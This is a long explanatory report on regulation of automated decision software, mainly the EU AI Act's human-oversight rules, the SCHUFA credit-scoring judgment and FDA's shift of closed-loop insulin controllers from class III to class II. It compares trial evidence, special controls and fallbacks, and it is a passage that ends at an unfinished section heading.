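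The other way a system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is by serving a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or access to credit. Many of these systems only advise. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The exemption can apply to narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. Software that translates or indexes job applications might qualify as preparatory. Software that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically, never qualifies. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt and documents that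 assessment, much as an American developer decides whether its decision support software falls outside device law.

The exemption depends on how much the software influences a decision, so software does not qualify just because there is a person at the end of the process. A recruiter who reads translated applications still has to judge the candidates, but one who receives a ranked list can simply follow the ranking.

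### What human oversight has to include

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. This test is broader than either MDR rule, since Rule 11 is mainly about harm and Rule 22 is mainly about autonomy.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The Act also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system supplies recommendations for human decisions, so developers must address this risk even in systems that only advise.

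These rules do not require a person to approve every action. A closed-loop insulin controller could comply if its user could monitor it and switch to a safe fallback. Stopping the pump alone would not be a safe fallback, because the user would still need background insulin. Stopping the controller also cannot undo doses it has already delivered.

Article 14 requires specific human steps in one case, the use of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Elsewhere, the Act requires conditions that make good review possible but does not set a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Reviewers who know about automation bias can still trust a system's output too readily.

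These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, the National Law Review reports. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general application date did not change, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes, so other parts of the law already apply.

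Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical devices. During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules in parallel and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the device makers' association. The December 2025 device proposal would reopen the question by making device law the primary framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The Commission could then add AI requirements to device law, and some governments want to extend its proposed powers to do so. The Commission's rules would then partly determine whether a doctor's software had to guard against automation bias.

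### A credit score that counted as a decision

European data protection law limits automated decisions in medicine and many other fields. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as a right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

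Leaving the final decision to someone else does not necessarily exempt a developer from Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

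The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not cover the agency that knew how the score worked, and the lender that made the formal decision might be unable to explain the score.

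The judgment suggests that software can be more than advisory even when a human takes the final step. SCHUFA never refused anyone a loan, and a bank employee could have ignored its score, but the score still largely determined the result. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that screens job applicants for a recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain score. Having the recruiter click to confirm each rejection would not change the agent's influence. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review must similarly be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

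Under SCHUFA, not every influential recommendation counts as an automated decision. Article 22 applies only to significant decisions about people that rely on their personal data, and the judgment leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score. How often people follow a recommendation is an imperfect measure of how strongly they draw on it. Suppose a score is right for 97 of 100 loan applicants. An employee who approves every output without looking will agree with it 100 times, and one who investigates each file and judges it perfectly will agree 97 times. Their agreement rates are almost the same, although only the second employee corrects the three errors.

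## How the artificial pancreas took over human tasks

European law puts closed-loop insulin systems in class III, and American regulators initially did the same. In November 2012, FDA published *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications*, its guidance on the evidence that makers of artificial pancreas systems should submit. In it, the agency predicted that the technology would develop incrementally.

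### Three designs in one class

FDA described three designs, which differ in when the software acts:

- A threshold suspend system stops or reduces insulin when glucose reaches a low limit or is about to.
- A control-to-range system also acts at a high limit, but leaves insulin alone between the two.
- A control-to-target system keeps adjusting insulin to hold glucose at a set level.

With a threshold suspend or control-to-range system, the FDA expected users to keep testing their blood, setting their background insulin and dosing for meals. A control-to-target system could in principle need only calibration from the user (entering a blood test result so that the sensor's readings match it). The FDA also allowed for a hybrid version, in which the user gives some or all of the insulin for a meal.

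In 2012 all three designs were in class III, regardless of how many steps they left to a human. A threshold suspend system can only withhold insulin, so it cannot cause an overdose by itself, yet it needed the same premarket approval as a system that ran the whole treatment.

### Stopping insulin while the user sleeps

The first system of this kind in the United States was the MiniMed 530G, which the FDA approved in September 2013 (Medtronic, 2013). Its pump sounded an alarm when the sensor reading fell to a limit set by the user, between 60 and 90 mg/dL. The user could cancel the suspension or let it go ahead. If the user did not respond, the pump stopped insulin for two hours and then restarted it. It could not suspend insulin again for another four hours, even if the reading was still low. Withholding insulin for too long is also dangerous, because a body without insulin produces acids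 called ketones, which can build up into diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

The software took over one execution step, stopping the pump, only for when the user would not do it. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *MINIMED 530G SYSTEM* (2013), Medtronic intended the feature for users who could not respond to the alarm, not for preventing or treating low glucose in general. Users still had to confirm the sensor's reading with a fingerstick, a drop of blood tested on a meter, before changing their treatment.

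The approval rested on modest evidence from two studies. One checked the sensor's accuracy in 90 people. In the other, 50 people with type 1 diabetes exercised in a clinic until their glucose fell, once with the feature on and once with it off. The pump suspended insulin as intended, but Innolitics notes that the number of sessions that ended because of severely low glucose showed no statistically significant difference.

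A larger trial, ASPIRE In-Home, provided better evidence, although FDA did not base its approval on it. Researchers randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 16 to 70, to use an equivalent pump and sensor for three months with the feature on (121) or off (126). Medtronic's *Important Message to Patients* reports that people with the feature had a low reading on 20.3% of nights, against 26.9% in the comparison group. Their longer nighttime lows averaged 85 minutes, against 119 in the comparison group. HbA1c barely changed in either group. Medtronic (2013) reported no serious adverse events among people using the feature. The trial's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recorded severe hypoglycemia in four people, all in the comparison group.

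The lengths of the suspensions suggest that the automation was useful mostly when the user was asleep. Half of all suspensions, day and night, lasted less than a minute and a half, presumably because an awake user dealt with the alarm. Only 9.4% ran for the full two hours, but 19.6% of nighttime suspensions did, and 1,444 of the 1,873 two-hour suspensions happened at night.

However, ketones seemed to be more common in people using the feature. At the end of a two-hour suspension, 2.2% of glucose readings were above 200 mg/dL, and two hours later 26.0% were. The trial had also selected people likely to benefit. To enter, they needed at least two long nighttime lows during a two-week trial run, and 57 of 320 candidates either had too few or did not wear the sensor enough. Medtronic later added the results and these warnings to the product's labeling, a change FDA approved in October 2015,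 according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015).

### Background insulin and the fingerstick

On September 28, 2016, FDA approved the MiniMed 670G for people aged 14 and older with type 1 diabetes. *FDA Approves First Automated Insulin Delivery Device* (Brennan, 2016) described it as the first device approved in the United States to monitor glucose and automatically provide suitable doses of basal (background) insulin. Until then, pumps had followed a basal schedule that the user and doctor programmed. The 670G could raise or lower the dose at every glucose reading, so for the first time a software error could deliver too much insulin. Users still counted carbohydrates and gave themselves doses for meals and to correct high glucose.

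The main study followed 124 people aged 14 to 75 at home for three months. It had no comparison group, so the researchers compared each person's results with their own from a two-week run-in before automation. Average HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. The 670G was in class III, like the pump that could only stop insulin delivery. Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System* lists it under the product code that FDA's 2012 guidance reserved for systems controlling a single hormone.

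The 670G's software could dose insulin from a sensor reading, but its users were not supposed to. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for a later version of the system still required people to base every change in treatment on a blood meter. This is probably because a person correcting a high reading gives several units at once, whereas the software changed the flow slightly and had another reading five minutes later. Regular blood testing remained a condition of use for years. The MiniMed 770G, a successor for children as young as two, was unsuitable for anyone who could not manage four blood tests a day or notice the pump's alarms, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System*.

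In December 2016, FDA first allowed users of a continuous glucose monitor, the Dexcom G5, to decide insulin doses from its readings alone, without a confirming fingerstick. Dexcom had compared the monitor's readings with laboratory and meter results in 130 people over seven days. Users still calibrated the monitor with two fingersticks a day.

This human step could catch sensor errors. In the dinner example, a fingerstick would have exposed the false reading, because a blood meter does not share the sensor's faults. The FDA let users skip the fingerstick once the maker had shown that the sensor's readings were accurate enough, and kept the monitor in class III.

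### Control-IQ enters class II

FDA next regulated the system's parts separately. In March 2018 it granted a De Novo request for the Dexcom G6, a monitor that needed no routine calibration, and created a class II category for sensors that supply readings to other devices. In February 2019 it created another for pumps that take commands from separate software, starting with Tandem's t:slim X2.

That December, FDA authorized Control-IQ, the software that connected them, for people aged 14 and older. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from past readings, earlier insulin and what the user has entered about food, exercise and sleep. Like the 670G, it adjusts background insulin every five minutes. It also gives a correction dose by itself when it predicts that glucose will rise too high, which the 670G left to the user. Control-IQ took over more from the user than the 670G did, yet FDA placed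 it in class II.

The evidence for Control-IQ was stronger than for the 670G. The FDA memorandum reproduced in Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2019) describes a six-month trial in which researchers randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to Control-IQ (112 people) or to a pump without automated dosing (56 people). Both groups wore the same type of sensor. Average HbA1c fell from 7.40% to 7.06% with Control-IQ and stayed at 7.39% without it. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% of the day with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. Time below 54 mg/dL was low in both groups, at 0.29% with Control-IQ and 0.35% without it.

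Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after the failure of an infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin from the pump. The Control-IQ group reported 13 episodes of high glucose or ketones and the comparison group reported 2, a larger gap than the groups' sizes would explain. But home ketone meters recorded similar numbers of raised readings in the two groups, 14 and 15. The FDA could not tell whether the system caused more episodes or its users reported more of them.

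The software also malfunctioned twice, and the researchers paused the trial each time. One fault wrongly suspended background insulin and gave unneeded correction doses, which users had no chance to reject because the system didn't require their approval. The other cut off insulin for about 45 participants, one of whom developed raised ketones. Neither fault caused severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis, and Tandem fixed both with software patches.

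Control-IQ also took over a smaller task, entering the current sensor reading when a user asked the bolus calculator for a dose. Users had previously typed it in themselves. Tandem compared about 17,000 doses that users accepted as calculated with about 1,900 for which they entered their own glucose value or changed the dose. Low readings over the next five hours were about equally common in both groups, except when glucose started above 250 mg/dL. In those cases, at least five consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL followed 13% of the accepted doses and 9% of the others.

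Users chose which doses to change, so this comparison cannot prove that their changes prevented lows. It is plausible that they did, because the calculator ignored whether glucose was rising or falling, and users could see that on the screen. Tandem responded by adding an explanation to its user guide and training, but kept the automatic entry.

### Later systems and a second class II route

Once Control-IQ had established the new type of device, other companies could use the lighter 510(k) process. Insulet's Omnipod 5 received clearance in January 2022. Its main study followed 240 people aged 6 to 70 for three months without a comparison group. HbA1c fell from 7.7% to 7.0% in children, and from 7.2% to 6.8% in adolescents and adults. Three people had severe hypoglycemia, which the investigators did not attribute to an automated delivery malfunction.

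In April 2023 FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, which added automatic correction doses to the 670G's functions. The supporting study followed 157 people aged 14 to 75, again without a comparison group, and HbA1c fell from 7.5% to 7.0%. The 780G did much the same job as Control-IQ but was in class III because Medtronic had added it to the 670G's premarket approval.

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, received 510(k) clearance a month later and left less to the user than any of its predecessors. A new user enters only a body weight, whereas other systems need insulin ratios and background rates worked out with a doctor. At meals, the user tells the iLet whether the meal is usual for them, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates. The software then chooses the dose and gives it without letting the user review or confirm the amount.

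In the iLet's main trial, researchers randomly assigned 326 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 79, to the iLet (219 people) or to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose monitor (107 people). Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group. There were 17.7 severe hypoglycemia events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. The difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.39), but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

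FDA then extended its clearance of several systems to type 2 diabetes, starting with Omnipod 5 in August 2024. In the study supporting that change, which had no comparison group, HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.4% in 305 adults over 13 weeks. Tandem had stronger evidence for Control-IQ+, an updated version of its controller. In a randomized trial of 319 adults with type 2 diabetes, HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with the system and 0.3 without it, and one person using the system had severe hypoglycemia. In October 2026 FDA also cleared twiist, a system from Sequel Med Tech, for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points in a 13-week trial of 307 adults, none of whom had severe hypoglycemia.

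Medtronic's controller has since moved to class II as well. On August 29, 2025, FDA cleared it through the 510(k) process under the name SmartGuard, with Control-IQ as the predicate (Innolitics, 2025). The same class II clearance covered software that suspends insulin at a low or predicted low reading, a function close to the one that needed premarket approval in 2013. In February 2026, FDA extended the clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes, according to the clearance letter that Innolitics reproduces. Users remain responsible for their meal doses.

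| Date | Product | What the software or device took over | What the user still did | Class and route | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2013 | MiniMed 530G | Stopping insulin when the user did not respond | All dosing; fingersticks | III, PMA | 50-person clinic crossover; 90-person sensor study |
| Sept. 2016 | MiniMed 670G | Adjusting background insulin | Meal and correction doses; fingersticks | III, PMA | 124 people, no comparison group |
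| Dec. 2016 | Dexcom G5 sensor | Confirming readings before a dose | All dosing; two calibrations a day | III, PMA | Accuracy in 130 people |
| March 2018 | Dexcom G6 sensor | Routine calibration | All dosing, unless linked to a controller | II, De Novo | Accuracy in 324 people |
| Feb. 2019 | t:slim X2 pump | Nothing by itself; accepts commands from a controller | All dosing, unless linked to a controller | II, De Novo | Tests of dose accuracy and communication |
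| Dec. 2019 | Control-IQ | Background insulin and some correction doses | Meal doses | II, De Novo | 168 people, randomized |
| Jan. 2022 | Omnipod 5 | Background insulin and corrections, in very small doses | Meal doses | II, 510(k) | 240 people, no comparison group |
| April 2023 | MiniMed 780G | Background insulin and some correction doses | Meal doses | III, PMA supplement | 157 people, no comparison group |
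| May 2023 | iLet | Also carbohydrate counting, dose settings and review of meal doses | Announcing meals by rough size | II, 510(k) | 326 people, randomized |
| Aug. 2024 | Omnipod 5, type 2 | No new task | Meal doses | II, 510(k) | 305 people, no comparison group |
| Aug. 2025 | SmartGuard | No new task | Meal doses | II, 510(k) | 222 people, no comparison group |
| Oct. 2026 | twiist, type 2 | No new task | Meal doses | II, 510(k) | 307 people, 13 weeks |

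The newest clearances mostly change the hardware. *Tandem Reports FDA Clearance for Tubeless Mobi; Shares Rise 12%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that FDA cleared a tubeless version of Tandem's Mobi pump in November 2026. Days later, MiniMed (2026), Medtronic's former diabetes business, announced clearance of a tubeless pump that people can wear for up to seven days. Changing a pump less often is a relief for the user, but it does not affect who decides the dose.

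### What made class II possible

FDA's device classes don't track autonomy. The iLet is more autonomous than the 530G but is in a lower class. In spring 2023, Control-IQ and the 780G were also in different classes, although they automated nearly the same tasks.

The difference came from how the makers built and submitted their systems. Medtronic submitted the 670G as a single package of sensor, pump, algorithm and blood meter, and FDA judged the package as a whole. Dividing the system into parts let FDA set requirements for each one, such as how accurate a sensor had to be before software could dose from it, how reliably a pump had to carry out commands, and what had to happen when the connection failed. A controller could then work with any sensor and pump that met those standards.

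By law, a device belongs in class II when FDA knows enough to write special controls for it. For Control-IQ, FDA listed twelve risks, including wrong doses, hidden software flaws, lost connections and incompatible parts, and matched each with measures to reduce it. Some of these measures involve people, such as training and usability tests, but none requires a person to approve each dose.

FDA had other reasons to favor this approach. Patients had described their experience with automated dosing to the agency, in writing and at public forums. According to Innolitics' copy of the memorandum, FDA also expected separate parts to give patients more choice and speed up innovation. The agency accepted some uncertainty, since it considered the trial too small to measure rare events and the participants too well educated and well off to represent all future users. It therefore ordered Tandem to follow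 at least 1,354 people for a year after the product went on sale, counting cases of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis.

The process has become lighter since then. When FDA issued a clearance for Control-IQ+ in May 2025, it also authorized a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker introduce specified changes later without a new submission (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2025). SmartGuard has such a plan too. In early 2026, FDA's website still listed the 2012 guidance as final, although most of the systems it describes as class III now have class II successors.

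This history is awkward for the grading rule. FDA lowered the class of insulin controllers while the software was taking over more human steps. Those steps still mattered, but between 2013 and 2019 sensors became accurate enough to replace the fingerstick, and FDA learned how controllers fail. A regulator that looked only at the missing human step would have overlooked both changes.

### Did automation cause the improvement?

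Glucose control improved in nearly all of these studies, but many of them can't show that having fewer human steps caused the improvement. The 670G, Omnipod 5 and 780G studies compared participants' results with their own earlier results. People who join a trial get training, attention from staff and regular reviews of their settings, any of which can lower HbA1c without a controller. In the Control-IQ trial, the comparison group received similar attention and its HbA1c hardly changed, which suggests that these effects were small there. But in Tandem's type 2 trial, the comparison group improved a third as much as the group using the controller.

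Better sensors explain part of the progress from one generation to the next. Readings from the 530G's sensor differed from laboratory values by an average of 13.6%, even when people calibrated it three or four times a day. A controller with that sensor would have had to be more cautious than one with a modern sensor. The fairest tests of automation are therefore trials that gave both groups the same sensor. ASPIRE In-Home and the Control-IQ trial did this, and both showed a benefit from automation.

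*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a six-month randomized trial whose comparison group injected insulin by hand. The trial can therefore show whether patients benefit from switching, but not how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm and how much from having a pump. Because blood sugar can be too high or too low during insulin treatment, the main measure depended on the patient's starting HbA1c. It was the fall in HbA1c for people who started above 8%, and time spent below 70 mg/dL for everyone else.

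On severe hypoglycemia, the outcome that matters most for safety, the trials are weak. The 112 people on Control-IQ had no severe events in six months, or about 56 person-years. When a study records no events, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the person-years observed:

3/56 ≈ 0.054 per person-year

The true rate could therefore have been as high as 5 events per 100 person-years. The comparison group also had no events but was half the size, so its true rate could have been as high as nearly 11. These results are compatible with Control-IQ preventing most severe lows, having no effect on them, or causing some.

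Software that adjusts background insulin and gives correction doses keeps the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes in range for longer than the same sensor with a pump they control themselves. The Control-IQ group's time in range rose by about ten percentage points, or nearly two and a half hours a day. Part of the reason is that the software works at night. The gap between the two groups in time above 180 mg/dL was about 10 percentage points during the day and 17 at night. People don't check their glucose while they sleep, so automating those hours removed little human oversight.

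### Removing the meal announcement

Most systems still need the user to report meals, and researchers are now trying to remove that step. Bellini describes a first trial of Vivera, MiniMed's next algorithm, in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Their time in range averaged 82.3% during three weeks of announcing every meal, 73.8% during three weeks of announcing none, and 76.7% during three weeks of announcing meals when they wished. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%, and the device caused no serious adverse events.

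This is the most direct test of removing a single human step, because the participants and the algorithm stayed the same. Without announcements, time in range fell by 8.5 percentage points, or about two hours a day. The phases ran in a fixed order, so something else could have changed between them, but the slow action of infused insulin would explain the drop.

The participants were also unusually good at managing their diabetes. Their average HbA1c was 6.9% at the start, and their glucose was already in range for about 83% of the day with the 780G. Without meal announcements, their time in range fell but stayed above the usual goal of 70%. Many other people announce meals less reliably. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that users often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them, which leads to poor control after eating.

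Full automation may help such people more. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reviews a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 20 days on a fully closed-loop system, CamAPS HX, and 20 days on conventional insulin treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% without it. One person had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period while the algorithm was not running, so patients still have to cope when the software stops doing a task they have handed over.

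The two trials studied different diseases and different alternatives, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the effect of removing a human step depends on how well the person was performing it. Researchers have begun to test the system in people who struggle with the manual tasks. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* draws on a crossover trial of 24 teenagers with an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. The system in that trial needs no meal announcements, but users can still intervene through optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings, which make it dose more or less strongly. A larger trial, COYOTE, is designed to compare the same system with standard treatment in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks, according to its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*.

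Not every small trial has found worse glucose control when users give the system less information about meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports on 16 teenagers at a camp who used open-source software for three days at a time with full carbohydrate entries, rough meal announcements or no announcements. Their average time in range was between 80% and 83% under all three conditions, but the study was too short and too small to detect a moderate difference.

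A person who confirms a dose can catch the software's mistake, so removing the confirmation button takes away a check. Announcing a meal gives the software information it doesn't have, so removing that step makes the software's task harder. Simply counting human steps would make the two changes look equal.

A consensus framework from October 2026 grades fully closed-loop systems by how much of the day users' glucose stays between 70 and 140 mg/dL, a tighter range than the usual one. Class 3 requires more than 50%, class 2 more than 70% and class 1 more than 90%. These classes are separate from FDA's. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains that every system must also work without mandatory meal or exercise announcements and keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. Trials must enroll representative participants and measure diabetes distress and quality of life, so that a developer can't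 qualify by testing only highly engaged users on low-carbohydrate diets.

Users of these systems will still have some tasks. Isaacs expects clinicians to keep teaching people to recognize a failed infusion site, the kind of fault that caused the one case of ketoacidosis in the Control-IQ trial. The controller can command more insulin when glucose rises, but it cannot replace a blocked or dislodged tube.

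## What FDA requires when software gives the dose

FDA placed insulin controllers in class II on the condition that their makers meet special controls. These controls are the nearest thing in American law to a list of what should replace a person who approves each dose. They are in section 862.1356 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the controls for advisory software are in section 862.1358. Both rules are still in the code, and FDA cleared Control-IQ+ again under the controller rule in April 2026.

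### Two rules for the same drug

FDA's rule for advisory software forbids makers from intending their product for "implementing automated insulin dosing". A company therefore cannot sell the software to drive a pump automatically. Because the ban covers only the maker's intent, a patient who injects every recommended dose without thinking breaks no rule.

The other requirements compare as follows:

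| Subject | Software that recommends (862.1358) | Software that commands (862.1356) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | Data showing that the recommendations are clinically valid | Data on how the device performs for its intended users in realistic situations, with more after sale if FDA asks |
| Users | Data showing that they understand the recommendations | A study showing that they can use the device safely, and a training plan for them and their clinicians |
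| Glucose readings | Accuracy requirements for the monitor, with clinical reasons | Readings only from monitors that FDA has cleared for this use, unless it accepts an alternative |
| Delivery | No automated dosing | Commands only to pumps that FDA has cleared for this use, unless it accepts an alternative |
| Wrong doses | A strategy to make errors rare and limit the harm from those that remain | An analysis showing that the maker has controlled every hazard and tested each control in the final design |
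| Connections | Secure and reliable data transmission | The same, plus proof that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns |
| Records | None listed | Commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, users' responses to alarms, and lost connections |
| Duties after sale | None listed | A plan that divides complaints, investigations and reports of harm among the makers of the connected parts |

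General controls apply to both types, so a maker of advisory software must still report serious harm to FDA.

Both rules require clinical data, but about different things. A patient can misread or ignore a valid recommendation, so FDA asks separately whether users understand it. A controller's maker has to show what happens to patients when the whole device runs, because the device delivers the insulin dose it calculates without waiting for a person to act.

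The list for controllers is longer partly because Control-IQ connects to separately cleared sensors and pumps. FDA needed most of the requirements for pairing devices securely, sharing technical specifications and dividing duties among manufacturers for this reason. A company that sold the sensor, algorithm and pump as one package would need fewer of them, even if its software were just as autonomous. Comparing three headings with eight therefore exaggerates how much FDA adds for removing a human step.

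### A clinician who can reject the advice

FDA wrote the rule for advisory software when it classified DreaMed's Advisor Pro. The program analyzes glucose, insulin and meal records from people with type 1 diabetes who use pumps. It recommends changes to the pump's background insulin rate and to the ratios used to calculate meal and correction doses. A clinician can approve, change or reject each recommendation before the patient receives it.

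The clinical evidence was limited. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, nine doctors in Germany, Israel and Slovenia each reviewed the records of 15 young patients. The program's advice was generally similar to theirs on background rates and carbohydrate ratios, but differed on correction doses. The doctors also disagreed with one another, so the study had no single right answer to compare the program with.

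In the other study, at a children's hospital in Israel, doctors adjusted treatment with the program's advice for six patients and without it for seven. The six spent more time in range and less time below 70 mg/dL than the seven, but FDA considered the study too small and too short to draw definite conclusions about benefit. By comparison, the trial behind Control-IQ had 168 participants.

FDA accepted this evidence partly because a clinician would see the advice first. It counted the clinician's power to reject an unsafe recommendation as a safeguard against bad glucose data, along with the program's limits on changes and its filters for invalid data. The agency also named overreliance by clinicians as a risk, but the summary reports no test of how many bad recommendations clinicians rejected. In DreaMed's usability study, 48 patients and caregivers and 15 clinicians worked through simulated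 tasks, but a clinician can complete every task correctly and still approve a wrong setting that looks reasonable.

Advisor Pro's intended use required a clinician's review, but the special controls do not mention this review and refer only to "users". FDA (2023) has since applied the same rule to Welldoc's BlueStar, an insulin dose calculator.

Some evidence suggests that patients use their own judgment. Unsworth and colleagues compared an adaptive dose calculator with a standard one in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin, and each person used both for 12 weeks. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, which reviews the trial, reports that participants accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's meal doses and 93.5% of the standard one's. Glucose control was about the same with both. These results cannot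 show whether the doses participants rejected were wrong.

### What the added controls replace

Besides approving doses, someone who manages insulin by hand notices odd readings, finds out why the pump is beeping and remembers how much insulin they took an hour ago. Most of the controls FDA adds for automatic dosing correspond to one of these tasks.

| What a person does | What FDA requires for a controller | What can still go wrong |
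|---|---|---|
| Doubts a strange reading | An accurate sensor, and safe operation when data fall outside set limits | A wrong reading looks normal |
| Notices a failing part | Parts that report low batteries, low insulin, sensor life and errors | No part detects the fault |
| Stops or changes the treatment | Safe treatment when a connection fails | The connection works but the dose is wrong |
| Checks that the dose went in | An approved pump that confirms commands | Insulin leaves the pump but leaks before it reaches the body |
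| Remembers what happened | A stored record of important events | Nobody reads the record |
| Complains to the maker | A named company responsible for each kind of problem | The user does not realize that the device caused the harm |
| Knows what suits this patient | Clinical data from intended users, and warnings for groups at risk | The patient differs from the people in the trial |

Some of the replacements are better than the person. A log records doses that a person might forget, and a controller can react to a lost connection while the person is asleep. The weakest replacement is probably the check that stands in for a person's doubt about a reading. The false reading of 220 mg/dL in the dinner example is ordinary for someone with diabetes, so a check for data outside set limits would miss it. Sensor standards make such errors less common, but the controller cannot check a suspicious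 reading with a fingerstick.

The rule has no replacement for other human functions, such as using information that the system never collects. If the woman has just vomited her lunch, she has a good reason to take less insulin, but the controller can respond only to her sensor readings and what she enters.

She can also notice a problem that nobody predicted. FDA requires makers to show that they have controlled all hazards, but engineers can only analyze the hazards they have thought of. The two software faults in the Control-IQ trial reached patients despite earlier testing.

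Finally, a person can decide that the usual glucose target is temporarily wrong. Omnipod 5 has a setting called Activity, which reduces insulin and temporarily raises the target to 150 mg/dL for periods such as exercise. The user has to turn it on, according to the clearance document reproduced by Innolitics. The controller can adjust insulin for either target, but the user chooses which one.

### What happens to a user with less to do

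These remaining tasks fall to a user who now pays less attention to the treatment. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) addresses this problem. This nonbinding guidance covers devices that adjust treatment from measurements of the body, including ventilators, anesthesia machines and insulin systems. It recommends dose limits, logs and fallbacks whether one company makes all the parts or several do. That suggests these controls are needed because treatment is automated, not only because separate parts must work together.

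FDA warns of automation bias and three related problems. Users may become complacent and monitor the device less often, lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to make decisions that the device normally makes. The longer a device has worked well, the less prepared its user might therefore be to take over. FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency in practice sessions, so that they learn how to respond.

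Automation can also hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a hospital device uses a drug to keep blood pressure steady, and the patient starts to bleed internally. The device gives more and more of the drug, so the pressure stays normal and the monitor's alarm stays silent. A nurse who adjusted the drug by hand would have noticed that the patient needed more of it. A person can therefore learn something useful from doing the execution step, even when it involves no difficult judgment. To make up for the lost information, FDA recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and has given, and sound an alarm where necessary.

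### Fallbacks and dose limits

A fallback is the safe state a system enters when a sensor, a connection or the software fails. Neither stopping insulin nor continuing it at a high rate is safe, so if Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the background insulin the user has programmed. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives.

This kind of fallback responds to missing data, but it would not respond to the woman's false reading of 220. Dose limits can help with both because they work even if nothing detects the error. FDA suggests limiting both the total amount delivered, including any that the body has not yet responded to, and how quickly the rate can change. But if the limits are too strict, the controller will be unable to treat someone whose reading really is high.

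If the fallback needs a person to act, FDA wants makers to consider how quickly that person can react, what training they need and whether they can reach the controls. The device should show why it changed modes and how much drug it has already given. Otherwise, a user who doesn't know about an automatic dose might give a second one for the same high reading.

When a maker's instructions rely on the user to recognize danger and intervene, FDA also asks for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The special controls for advisory software have no equally direct requirement, although such software depends on its user for every dose. A regulator that graded systems by which steps they leave to people would need such evidence for advisory software too, because it would be assuming that those steps work.

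### Testing on simulated patients

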